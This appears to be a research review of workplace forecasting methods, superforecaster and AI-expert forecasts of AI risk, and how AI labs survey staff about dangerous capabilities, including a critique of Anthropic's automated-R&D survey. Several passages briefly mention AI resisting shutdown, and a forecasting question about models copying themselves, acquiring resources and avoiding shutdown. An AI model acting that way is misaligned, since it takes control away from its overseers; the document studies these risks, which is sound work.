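Most people don't enjoy forecasting. Story says that the public forecasting sites share many users, so the pool of enthusiasts is smaller than it looks. A company of 100,000 people can manage with its 100 keenest forecasters, but a small one may struggle to find enough enthusiasts.

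Story is open about having an alternative to sell. *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, from Telling the Future, describes him as a superforecaster and the director of the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for decision-makers. The Centre gives a panel of well-calibrated forecasters one big topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The panel writes its own smaller questions, explains its reasoning in comments, and forecasts what would happen under different conditions. This deals well with the first two objections, but outside forecasters wouldn't normally see a lab's confidential results, which are the main reason to ask the lab's staff.

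### Where people have reasons to mislead

Story makes an exception for subjects on which people have strong reasons to lie, or are sincerely mistaken because emotions run high. The prospect of a bad score deters some of the liars, and over time the scores expose those who are mistaken. Story's example is a disease outbreak, when institutions are protecting themselves from blame and few people try to tell the public plainly how large the risk is.

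A researcher at an AI lab who thinks a safeguard will fail may not want to say so shortly before a launch. Scoring forecasts encourages honesty only if the penalty for a bad forecast outweighs the reason for misleading. Suppose a manager believes that a project has a 30% chance of finishing on time but says 80% to protect its budget. The lie worsens the manager's expected Brier score by the square of the gap, or 0.25, which is a small penalty if the budget is at stake.

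A contest should work better for the people around that manager, who know nearly as much and have less to lose, and for questions that resolve quickly and often. If someone plays down the risk of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening, the scores will probably never show it.

### Tournaments as a way to find good forecasters

Story's other exception is a tournament run to find talented forecasters whom an organisation can consult later. Story compares this to medieval jousting. A tournament showed who was good at fighting, but nobody fought a battle by its rules. Story recalls that superforecaster friends were right early in the pandemic about masks, quarantines and vaccines, and that they shared most of this on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings rather than in their official forecasts. (People remember friends who were right better than friends who were wrong, so this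 is a fairly weak anecdote.)

The Good Judgment Project provides much better evidence that tournaments can find talent. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the project's winning strategy as picking out the top performers each year and putting them in elite teams. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. Tetlock and colleagues found that superforecasters as a group didn't fall back towards the average at all. However, good teammates probably improved their scores, which may have hidden some decline.

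A lab would find it harder to identify talent because it would have fewer questions. Forecasters in the project answered about 48 questions each in the first year and 65 in the second. If psychologists' standard formula for how reliability falls as a test gets shorter applies here, scores in two contests of 12 questions each would have a correlation of only about 0.3. Someone in the top half of the first would then be in the top half of the second about 59% of the time, compared with 73% for contests as long as the project's. According to Samotsvety, Good Judgment requires candidates to forecast at least 100 questions on its public site and then pass a three-month trial.

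Even a noisy ranking may be useful if the alternative is to trust whoever is most senior. One commenter on Arb's review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for the US government, thought the main promise of forecasting platforms was that they could identify experts more reliably than a PhD does. A lab could run short contests for a couple of years and pool the scores before deciding whom to believe.

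### The report for Upstart

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland wrote Samotsvety's 2021 report for Upstart, a lending company that uses AI. All three are experienced forecasters, but the report doesn't call any of them a superforecaster and describes their group as somewhat less formidable than Good Judgment.

The superforecasters argue that a company prediction market has to be cheap to run, give managers information worth more than the market costs, attract enough traders, and avoid damaging morale. Getting information that valuable is hard. A good question is one that staff have useful knowledge about, that bears on a choice managers haven't yet made, and whose answer everyone can agree on afterwards. Questions about outside events attract more traders but seldom change a decision, while questions closely tied to a decision may interest only the few people who know about it.

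Traders also want questions that resolve soon and are unlikely to be cancelled. Samotsvety gives the example of a question about US holiday sales that organisers had to cancel because the data provider changed its method. If a question has a 30% chance of being cancelled, a trader who would otherwise expect to gain 10 points from it can expect only 7, and has less reason to do the research. AI labs often replace or revise their tests, so they would often have to cancel questions.

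The report's examples imply that staff time can cost more than prizes. If 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs $1,000 to $40,000. The report's guess for Google's first market is $1.5 million in total wages, but its range of $50,000 to $15 million is too wide to be much use. Lifland also mentions being drawn into spending too much time on forecasting sites to improve a score.

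A market can damage morale because many of its traders lose. Some traders also end up wanting a colleague's project to be late because they have bet that it will be. And if the market does improve decisions, the improvement may be too small to notice, so managers lose interest when the trial ends.

Samotsvety lists 27 well-known organisations that have used prediction markets and says that most stopped after a short time. Early results were often good. At Siemens in the 1990s, a market predicted that a software project would certainly miss its deadline, although the usual planning tools suggested it could finish on time. But Hewlett-Packard's markets seem to have ended along with its collaboration with academics at Caltech, and academics seldom write up why a company lost interest. The published studies therefore make the idea look more successful than it has been.

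The three writers disagree about what to conclude. Sempere reasons that if these markets were worth the trouble, companies like Google and Microsoft would already be using them. But Gleangen had already been running at Google for 18 months when they wrote the report. A note added later says that Google started a new market after the report, but the market came first. Still, Google's managers used Gleangen so little that it is only weak evidence that such markets are worth the trouble.

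Yagudin thinks companies neglect many good management methods, so their dropping prediction markets isn't strong evidence against them. Yagudin would consider small markets, or preferably tournaments, in which engineers and data scientists forecast things they should be thinking about anyway, such as how much a new source of data will improve a model. Lifland would start with whatever takes the least staff time and expand only if it keeps proving useful. All three are more confident that company markets fail to catch on than about why.

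### Cheaper ways to ask

The report's alternatives differ mainly in how much time they take and how competitive they are. The simplest is a survey, or a conversation with people who are likely to know. For questions that don't need inside knowledge, a company can pay outsiders. In 2021 the report put the cost of a Metaculus tournament at roughly $1,000 to $5,000.

Unlike a prediction market, an internal tournament doesn't make one colleague's gain another's loss, and forecasters can update every couple of weeks instead of watching a price. But Samotsvety thinks most of the reasons companies abandon markets also apply to tournaments. Participants who want to win still have a reason to keep their best arguments private.

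The Delphi method encourages people to share their arguments by having them forecast anonymously over several rounds. First everyone writes down a probability and the reasons for it. Then they read each other's reasons, or a summary, without knowing who wrote what, and forecast again. This stops the most confident or senior person from dominating the discussion. A group can finish in an afternoon.

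Samotsvety also suggests a market in which people only have to enter their probabilities, and a program bets for them using the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's budget to stake. The resulting price is the average of everyone's forecasts, weighted by how many points each person has.

Suppose the three researchers start with 100 points each and forecast 30%, 60% and 90%. The price is 60%. If the model passes, each person's points are multiplied by their own probability divided by the price, leaving them with 50, 100 and 150. If they repeat their forecasts on the next question, the price will be 70%, because the optimist now has three times the pessimist's weight. If the model had failed, the pessimist would have had 175 points and the optimist 25. The group's forecast gives more weight to people who have been right, and researchers don't have to monitor prices. One question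 is very little evidence, though, so a lab might want to limit how fast the weights change.

### Scoring the forecasts a company already makes

When Samotsvety posted the report on a public forum, a commenter replied that it had considered too narrow a use of forecasting. Accountants already project revenue, sales teams estimate sales, and engineers say when they will finish. A company could ask them for probabilities and apply a scoring rule without setting up a competition for all its staff. The commenter also suggested trying a tournament with a few suitable teams, limiting it to between 5 and 20 questions a year, or keeping everything in a spreadsheet.

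This reply answers several of Story's objections. Someone already wanted these forecasts, so they are about things managers care about. Forecasters are already paid to make them, so it hardly matters whether they enjoy it. Recording a probability takes about a minute. One of the report's writers agreed that small experiments were a good idea, but hadn't got the impression that anyone at Upstart was willing to put in the time.

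A sales team may use its estimate as a target or to argue for a larger budget, as Google's data-centre planners did with theirs. Scoring that estimate for accuracy gives the team two conflicting goals. The company would do better to keep the official estimate and ask separately, "What is the chance that we reach it?"

### Superforecasters as critics of AI experts

Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* describes a way to use superforecasters without a competition. Murray qualified as a Superforecaster by scoring in the top 2% in the third season of the Good Judgment Project. Murray is now research lead at SaferAI, which develops risk management tools for governments and AI companies, and leads a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on about 100 experts.

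Murray runs Delphi studies that estimate the risks of AI. Participants discuss the questions as a group, share their reasons in writing and then update their forecasts. In one session, a superforecaster joined to challenge the thinking of experts on cyber and biological risk. Murray has also considered having permanent teams argue for and against a forecast, as Good Judgment does, but hasn't tested this.

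An outside critic like this could be useful to a lab. The experts know how the models work, while the superforecaster can ask how often similar things have happened and what would change the experts' minds. But Murray doesn't report whether the challenge changed or improved anyone's estimate, and it may take years to find out whose estimate of these risks was better.

No lab employee seems to have published an account of working with superforecasters, or of competing at work as one. The Swift Centre's executive director lists Google DeepMind among the organisations they have led projects for. This suggests that at least one lab has sought this kind of help, but it doesn't show what the lab asked or whether it used the answers.

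### Which objections hold at an AI lab

A six-figure bill would deter many companies but not a lab that trains frontier models, which would find it harder to spare its researchers' time. One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that they spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day making forecasts but several hours a day reading the news and listening to podcasts. No lab could spare its researchers for that long. But researchers already learn about their lab's own models through their ordinary work, so fifteen minutes a day might be enough for questions about those models.

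Lab staff are also more likely than most to enjoy forecasting, or at least to be comfortable with probabilities. Programmers were overrepresented among Prophit's traders, and Yagudin recommends recruiting engineers and data scientists. But the pool is small. At Gleangen's rates of participation, a lab with 2,000 staff would have about 160 people who had ever bet and 11 who traded each month, and fewer still on questions that only some staff have permission to see. Participation would surely be higher at a lab whose staff already argue about AI progress, but the lab should still prefer tournaments or Delphi panels, which can work with a dozen people, to markets in which staff trade with each other.

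At a lab, the questions that are easy to score are probably closer to the questions that matter than they are in Story's North Korean example. Labs already test their models against written criteria, and some of their safety decisions depend on the results. A question like "Will the next model score above 80% on this test?" is easy to resolve and, though still a proxy, fairly close to what the leaders need to know.

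Story's warning about questions that nobody asks applies fully to AI labs, because new models sometimes have abilities their developers didn't expect, and no one can bet on a danger before someone has described it. Written comments could help, because a researcher explaining a forecast may mention something the organiser hadn't considered.

Finding out which researchers have good judgement would be useful to a lab, perhaps more useful than many of the forecasts themselves. Arb's review gave a 40% chance that, for complex subjects such as machine learning, it would be better to consult competent practitioners who are excited about forecasting than generalists. A lab can test this fairly easily on its own staff.

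It is harder to know whether skill on short-term questions carries over to the risks that worry people most. In the Good Judgment Project, people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others. But Kokotajlo points out that the project's questions generally had answers within a year, and that in Tetlock's earlier research experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. If a researcher correctly forecasts next month's test results, that is some reason to trust their forecast for the month after, but less reason to trust their forecast of whether AI will cause a disaster within ten years.

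## How well superforecasters and AI experts have forecast AI

In 2022 Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people who are good at forecasting the next year have any skill at forecasting the next 80. Their team, now the Forecasting Research Institute, asked superforecasters and experts how likely AI, nuclear war and other threats were to kill a large part of humanity. It also asked dozens of questions that would have answers within a few years.

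### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Karger described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Everyone began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote over five million words explaining their forecasts, or about 30,000 each.

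The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, and offered prizes for good written arguments. Participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid, so for distant questions the organisers paid them for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. But Karger says the headline figures are mostly people's own stated beliefs, which carried no financial reward.

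*The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, raises the worry that no one can be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, which might lead superforecasters to lower their estimates. Experts might instead be protecting their reputations. Most of the money was for other things, so this probably matters less than it sounds, but it also means forecasters had little financial reason to get the extinction number right.

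### The forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
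| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimates of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were about six times as high as the superforecasters', and about eight times as high for extinction. The two groups almost exactly agreed about natural threats such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts don't give higher estimates for every risk. Unlike AI, natural threats have a historical record that forecasters can start from.

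Many of the arguments were about logistics. People with low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. People with high estimates replied that an AI might want to prevent humans from shutting it down, and might only need to succeed once.

Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among efforts to reduce these risks. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 0.38% can still think too few people are working on it.

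The wording of a question could matter as much as who answered it. In a survey after the tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Yet Karger reports that superforecasters expected an "advanced" AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2060. They seem to have thought that AI would have those capabilities decades before it could do people's jobs. An AI lab that asked its researchers about only one of these milestones would get a misleading picture of what they expect.

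### How little the debate changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Superforecasters and experts disagreed about as much after four months of discussion as they had before, even though they were offered money for persuading others.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was moderately useful for a couple of weeks and then dragged on for most of three months. McCluskey thought that having 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why this time might be different.

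Views on when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap, and most of the disagreement was about what would happen once AGI existed. In the later survey, participants said how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. These medians differ from the figures in the table because fewer people answered and the survey defined extinction less precisely.

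The institute called back a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept their forecasts, according to an Astral Codex Ten post that a reader of Hadshar quotes.

### What participants complained about

The organisers recruited through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which invited anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on these risks. They also approached people in universities, industry and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert.

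Some participants were surprised to be admitted. One, whose comment appears under Hadshar's summary, had found the tournament through a blog and claimed no relevant qualifications. Another believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster and said, "I'm really not". A third recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. These are anecdotes from a few annoyed people, and it isn't clear how many such answers there were. Using medians also reduces the effect of such answers, since one absurd forecast out of 88 hardly changes the median.

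The choice of experts is a more serious problem. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, so the experts probably gave higher estimates than a random sample of AI researchers would have. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and says they don't represent experts in general.

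Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters (about 51% compared with 19%). One participant spent around 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waited, often for more than a week, for anyone to comment on it. Another said a written comment thread was the wrong place for such complicated arguments and wanted to set up calls.

Karger agrees that dropout was a big problem for measuring persuasion, but doubts that it affected the final estimates much. Those who stayed hardly changed their minds, and he thinks those who left probably wouldn't have either, though this is a guess because he has the least data on them. He also read many of the discussions and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He defends the study by saying that critics can always claim people should have thought harder,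 and that no earlier study of these risks had participants do as much work. Next time he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

The way the organisers presented the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. The background material for tournament participants listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. An institute employee thought experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities would be less suggestible than the public. That's plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

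### Which forecasts had come true by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the first 38 questions to resolve out of 172, a total that presumably counts each question's deadlines separately. AI had progressed much faster than either the superforecasters or the AI experts expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

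| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent tests, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed most of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four, though they still favour the experts.

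In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on AI benchmarks from forecasters on the site Hypermind. They underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety. One tournament team noted these recent errors, but the tournament's participants went on to underestimate progress as well.

Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

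Part of the explanation may be that experts also expected fast progress in green technology, where they were wrong. They thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters said 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Most of these experts were not the ones who forecast AI, but experts in both fields seem to have expected technology to move quickly, and it did so only in AI.

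Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the assumption of no change but not the trend line. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both methods.

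### The sceptics and the worried

Low engagement might have explained why nobody changed their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed strongly about AI, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Karger says the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

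Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. By the end they mostly understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their views. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that people disagree about AI because they haven't listened properly. Spending 1,000 hours might have changed their views more, but nothing in the results suggests it.

The organisers also hoped to find cruxes, questions about the near future whose answers would change people's minds. If the sceptics and the concerned expected different things by 2030, everyone could wait and see who was right. Answering the best crux they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

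One of the cruxes shows why. It asked whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI models, would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, a consistent sceptic's estimate should fall to

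(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 = 0.091%

which is barely a change. The sceptics therefore expected to reach 2030 with almost the same opinion they started with, even though they had named something that would seriously worry them.

The groups agreed about more than this suggests. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Such outcomes included extinction, and the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. Spread evenly, 30% over 1,000 years is about 3.5% a century, so the sceptics seem to think most of the danger lies after 2100. No one has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

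Karger thinks the remaining disagreement is about the longer run and about how fragile the world is. In the original tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Some of them may just be pessimistic, but someone could also reasonably believe that governments respond badly to every kind of crisis.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

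In AI Digest's 2025 survey, which Epoch AI analysed with the organisers, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

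| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
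| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts good, except the one for Cybench. That judgment is a little generous to the OSWorld forecast. Epoch AI later corrected the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the forecast was about 13 points too low.

The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors cancelled out in the overall median.

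Still, the respondents had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

Respondents were furthest off on revenue: the companies made almost twice as much as forecast, even though the respondents were some of the people most bullish on AI progress. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, and the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because they thought about it so much themselves.

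The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise new weapons threats. But OpenAI's criteria also allowed the higher rating if a model gave novices meaningful help, which respondents didn't expect either and which is apparently what happened.

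A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework. An employee working on the framework might have anticipated this, but a member of the public had to forecast what models would be able to do, what OpenAI would acknowledge, and whether it would keep the category through the year.

### Whether short-run accuracy says anything about long-run risk

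The tournament's short-run scores have so far not shown whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, although the organisers had hoped they would. The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, in AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on their benchmark forecasts as those who expected such machines later.

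There could still be a connection. Suppose better forecasters did tend to give lower risk estimates, with a true correlation of −0.2, but the scores were so noisy that scores on a second set of questions would correlate with the first set's at only 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about −0.2 × √0.3 = −0.11, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

The best argument for using short-run results to judge long-run forecasts is that long-run estimates depend on beliefs about the near future. If superforecasters thought AI was unlikely to cause a disaster partly because they thought it was overhyped, the Olympiad result, which they had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, should make them less confident. The Good Judgment Project also found that forecasting skill carries over between subjects to some extent, although most of its questions had answers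 within a year.

However, a forecast of extinction depends on much more than AI's abilities, including whether governments regulate AI, whether armies hand it control of weapons, and how well people defend themselves. One reader of Hadshar's summary argued that such a forecast is partly about geopolitics, on which superforecasters have the better record. Another replied that past cases are a much poorer guide to AI. The data can't settle this, since neither group has ever had a forecast of this kind scored.

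Early results can also be unfair to people who expect slow progress. If one person expects a milestone in 2026 and another expects it in 2045, an early success immediately shows that the second was wrong, while the first can't be shown to be badly wrong until several years have passed. The Olympiad question has this problem, but superforecasters also did worse than experts on questions about a test score on a fixed date, which don't have it.

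Waiting longer will probably do little to show which group forecasts AI risk better. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that 2030 would end without an AI catastrophe, and the AI experts gave 99.65%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. Reaching the end of the century without extinction would favour them by about 1.03 to 1, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

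The questions due in 2030 are more promising where the groups disagree about less drastic outcomes. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, it would be the superforecasters' second large error about the speed of AI progress, though it would still not show what AGI does next.

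Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be enormously valuable even if they were better only one to five years ahead. A lab deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards is working well within that range. It can use scores on short-run forecasts to decide whose forecast of a dangerous capability to believe, even though those scores don't show who is right about 2100.

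### Forecasters outside the labs

Few of the people in these studies had inside knowledge of a leading AI lab. The tournament's experts included people from industry, but its AI medians come from only about 30 people and don't separate lab staff from the rest. In the AI Digest survey, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. The studies therefore can't show how much seeing an unreleased model's test results would have improved someone's forecasts, although it would obviously have helped on questions such as Cybench or the Olympiad.

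A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, may include more such people. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched it in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. Asking the same people repeatedly should build individual track records much faster than a single tournament can. But panel members who work at labs can't cite confidential results to explain their forecasts, even though that evidence is what makes their forecasts most useful.

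## How AI labs ask staff about risk today

AI labs rely on people's judgement when they decide how dangerous a model is. They mostly survey or talk to their own staff, and occasionally ask outside forecasters. No lab seems to have published a score for any of these judgements, so outsiders can't tell whose have been accurate. Most of the evidence of how labs gather them comes from system cards, in which labs describe a new model's tests and risks. To its credit, Anthropic describes its surveys in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

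### The forecasters OpenAI recruited before GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it worried that the launch would push rival companies to move faster and cut corners on safety, which its *GPT-4 System Card* calls "acceleration risk". OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong track records in forecasting competitions to predict how the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect some concrete indicators of that risk. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

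OpenAI made good use of forecasters by consulting them while it could still change its plans. But it had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched GPT-4 without waiting another six months. It published the direction of the forecasts but not the probabilities.

Nobody could have scored all of these forecasts. Suppose the forecasters had given a 60% chance that a rival would rush out a similar model if OpenAI launched in March, and a 40% chance if it launched in September. OpenAI launched in March, so nobody could score the September forecast, and the advice to wait depends on the difference between the two. OpenAI could still have scored the March forecasts to learn which forecasters to listen to before the next launch.

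### Asking whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a capability threshold for models that could automate AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development might improve faster than anyone can make it safe. Anthropic used to test for this with research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. By early 2026 its models had beaten the best human results on most of them. The tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, so Anthropic asked its researchers instead.

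Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than the lowest option. Anthropic messaged those five people directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

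The evaluation group METR examined this survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this view on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk.

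The survey's worst fault was its answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. A lab should react very differently to those two numbers. The wide range also makes the survey almost useless for checking anyone's judgement later. If the model didn't become a replacement within three months, a person who chose that option could have a Brier score anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

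The respondents also knew what their answers would be used for. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stronger safeguards), and respondents read at the start that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate the model's abilities. That seems plausible, although a researcher who wanted stronger safeguards would have had a reason to overstate them. A survey doesn't penalize people for slanting their answers in either direction, whereas a proper scoring rule does, at least slightly.

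METR considered the follow-up messages a minor problem, partly because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard. But it had seen only summaries of the conversations, and questioning only people who say yes would bias the results even if everyone were polite. If three people say yes because they misread the threshold as easier than it is, and three others say no because they misread it as harder, this method removes three false alarms but misses three real warnings.

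Anthropic also miscounted. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer. METR pointed this out and expected Anthropic to correct it.

If 16 randomly chosen researchers all say no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree (at the 95% confidence level). The small sample matters less than this might suggest, because Anthropic wants to know what the model can do, and 16 people who have used it heavily may know more about that than 500 who haven't. METR therefore also asked for a better description of how long the respondents had used the model and what access they had.

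### How the evidence changed from card to card

Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

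In the reported results, the number of people who declined to call a replacement unlikely rose from none of 16 for Opus 4.6 to five of 18 for the stronger model. This increase comes entirely from the follow-up messages. Before them, five of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 had also declined to call a replacement unlikely, which is 31%, compared with 28% for the stronger model. With samples this small, the difference has a standard error of about 16 points, so the surveys can't show whether staff had become more worried.

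According to Mythos Preview's card, Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold mainly on the basis of its own extensive daily use of the model. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement by talking to employees and watching how research was going, and admits that its basis is hard to explain to outsiders.

By September, the survey no longer had a section in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The most significant factor in Anthropic's assessment is again that staff had used the model in their own work and didn't think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic supports this with an index of benchmark scores and with CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. It also asked METR to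 test the model, but METR relied partly on benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic.

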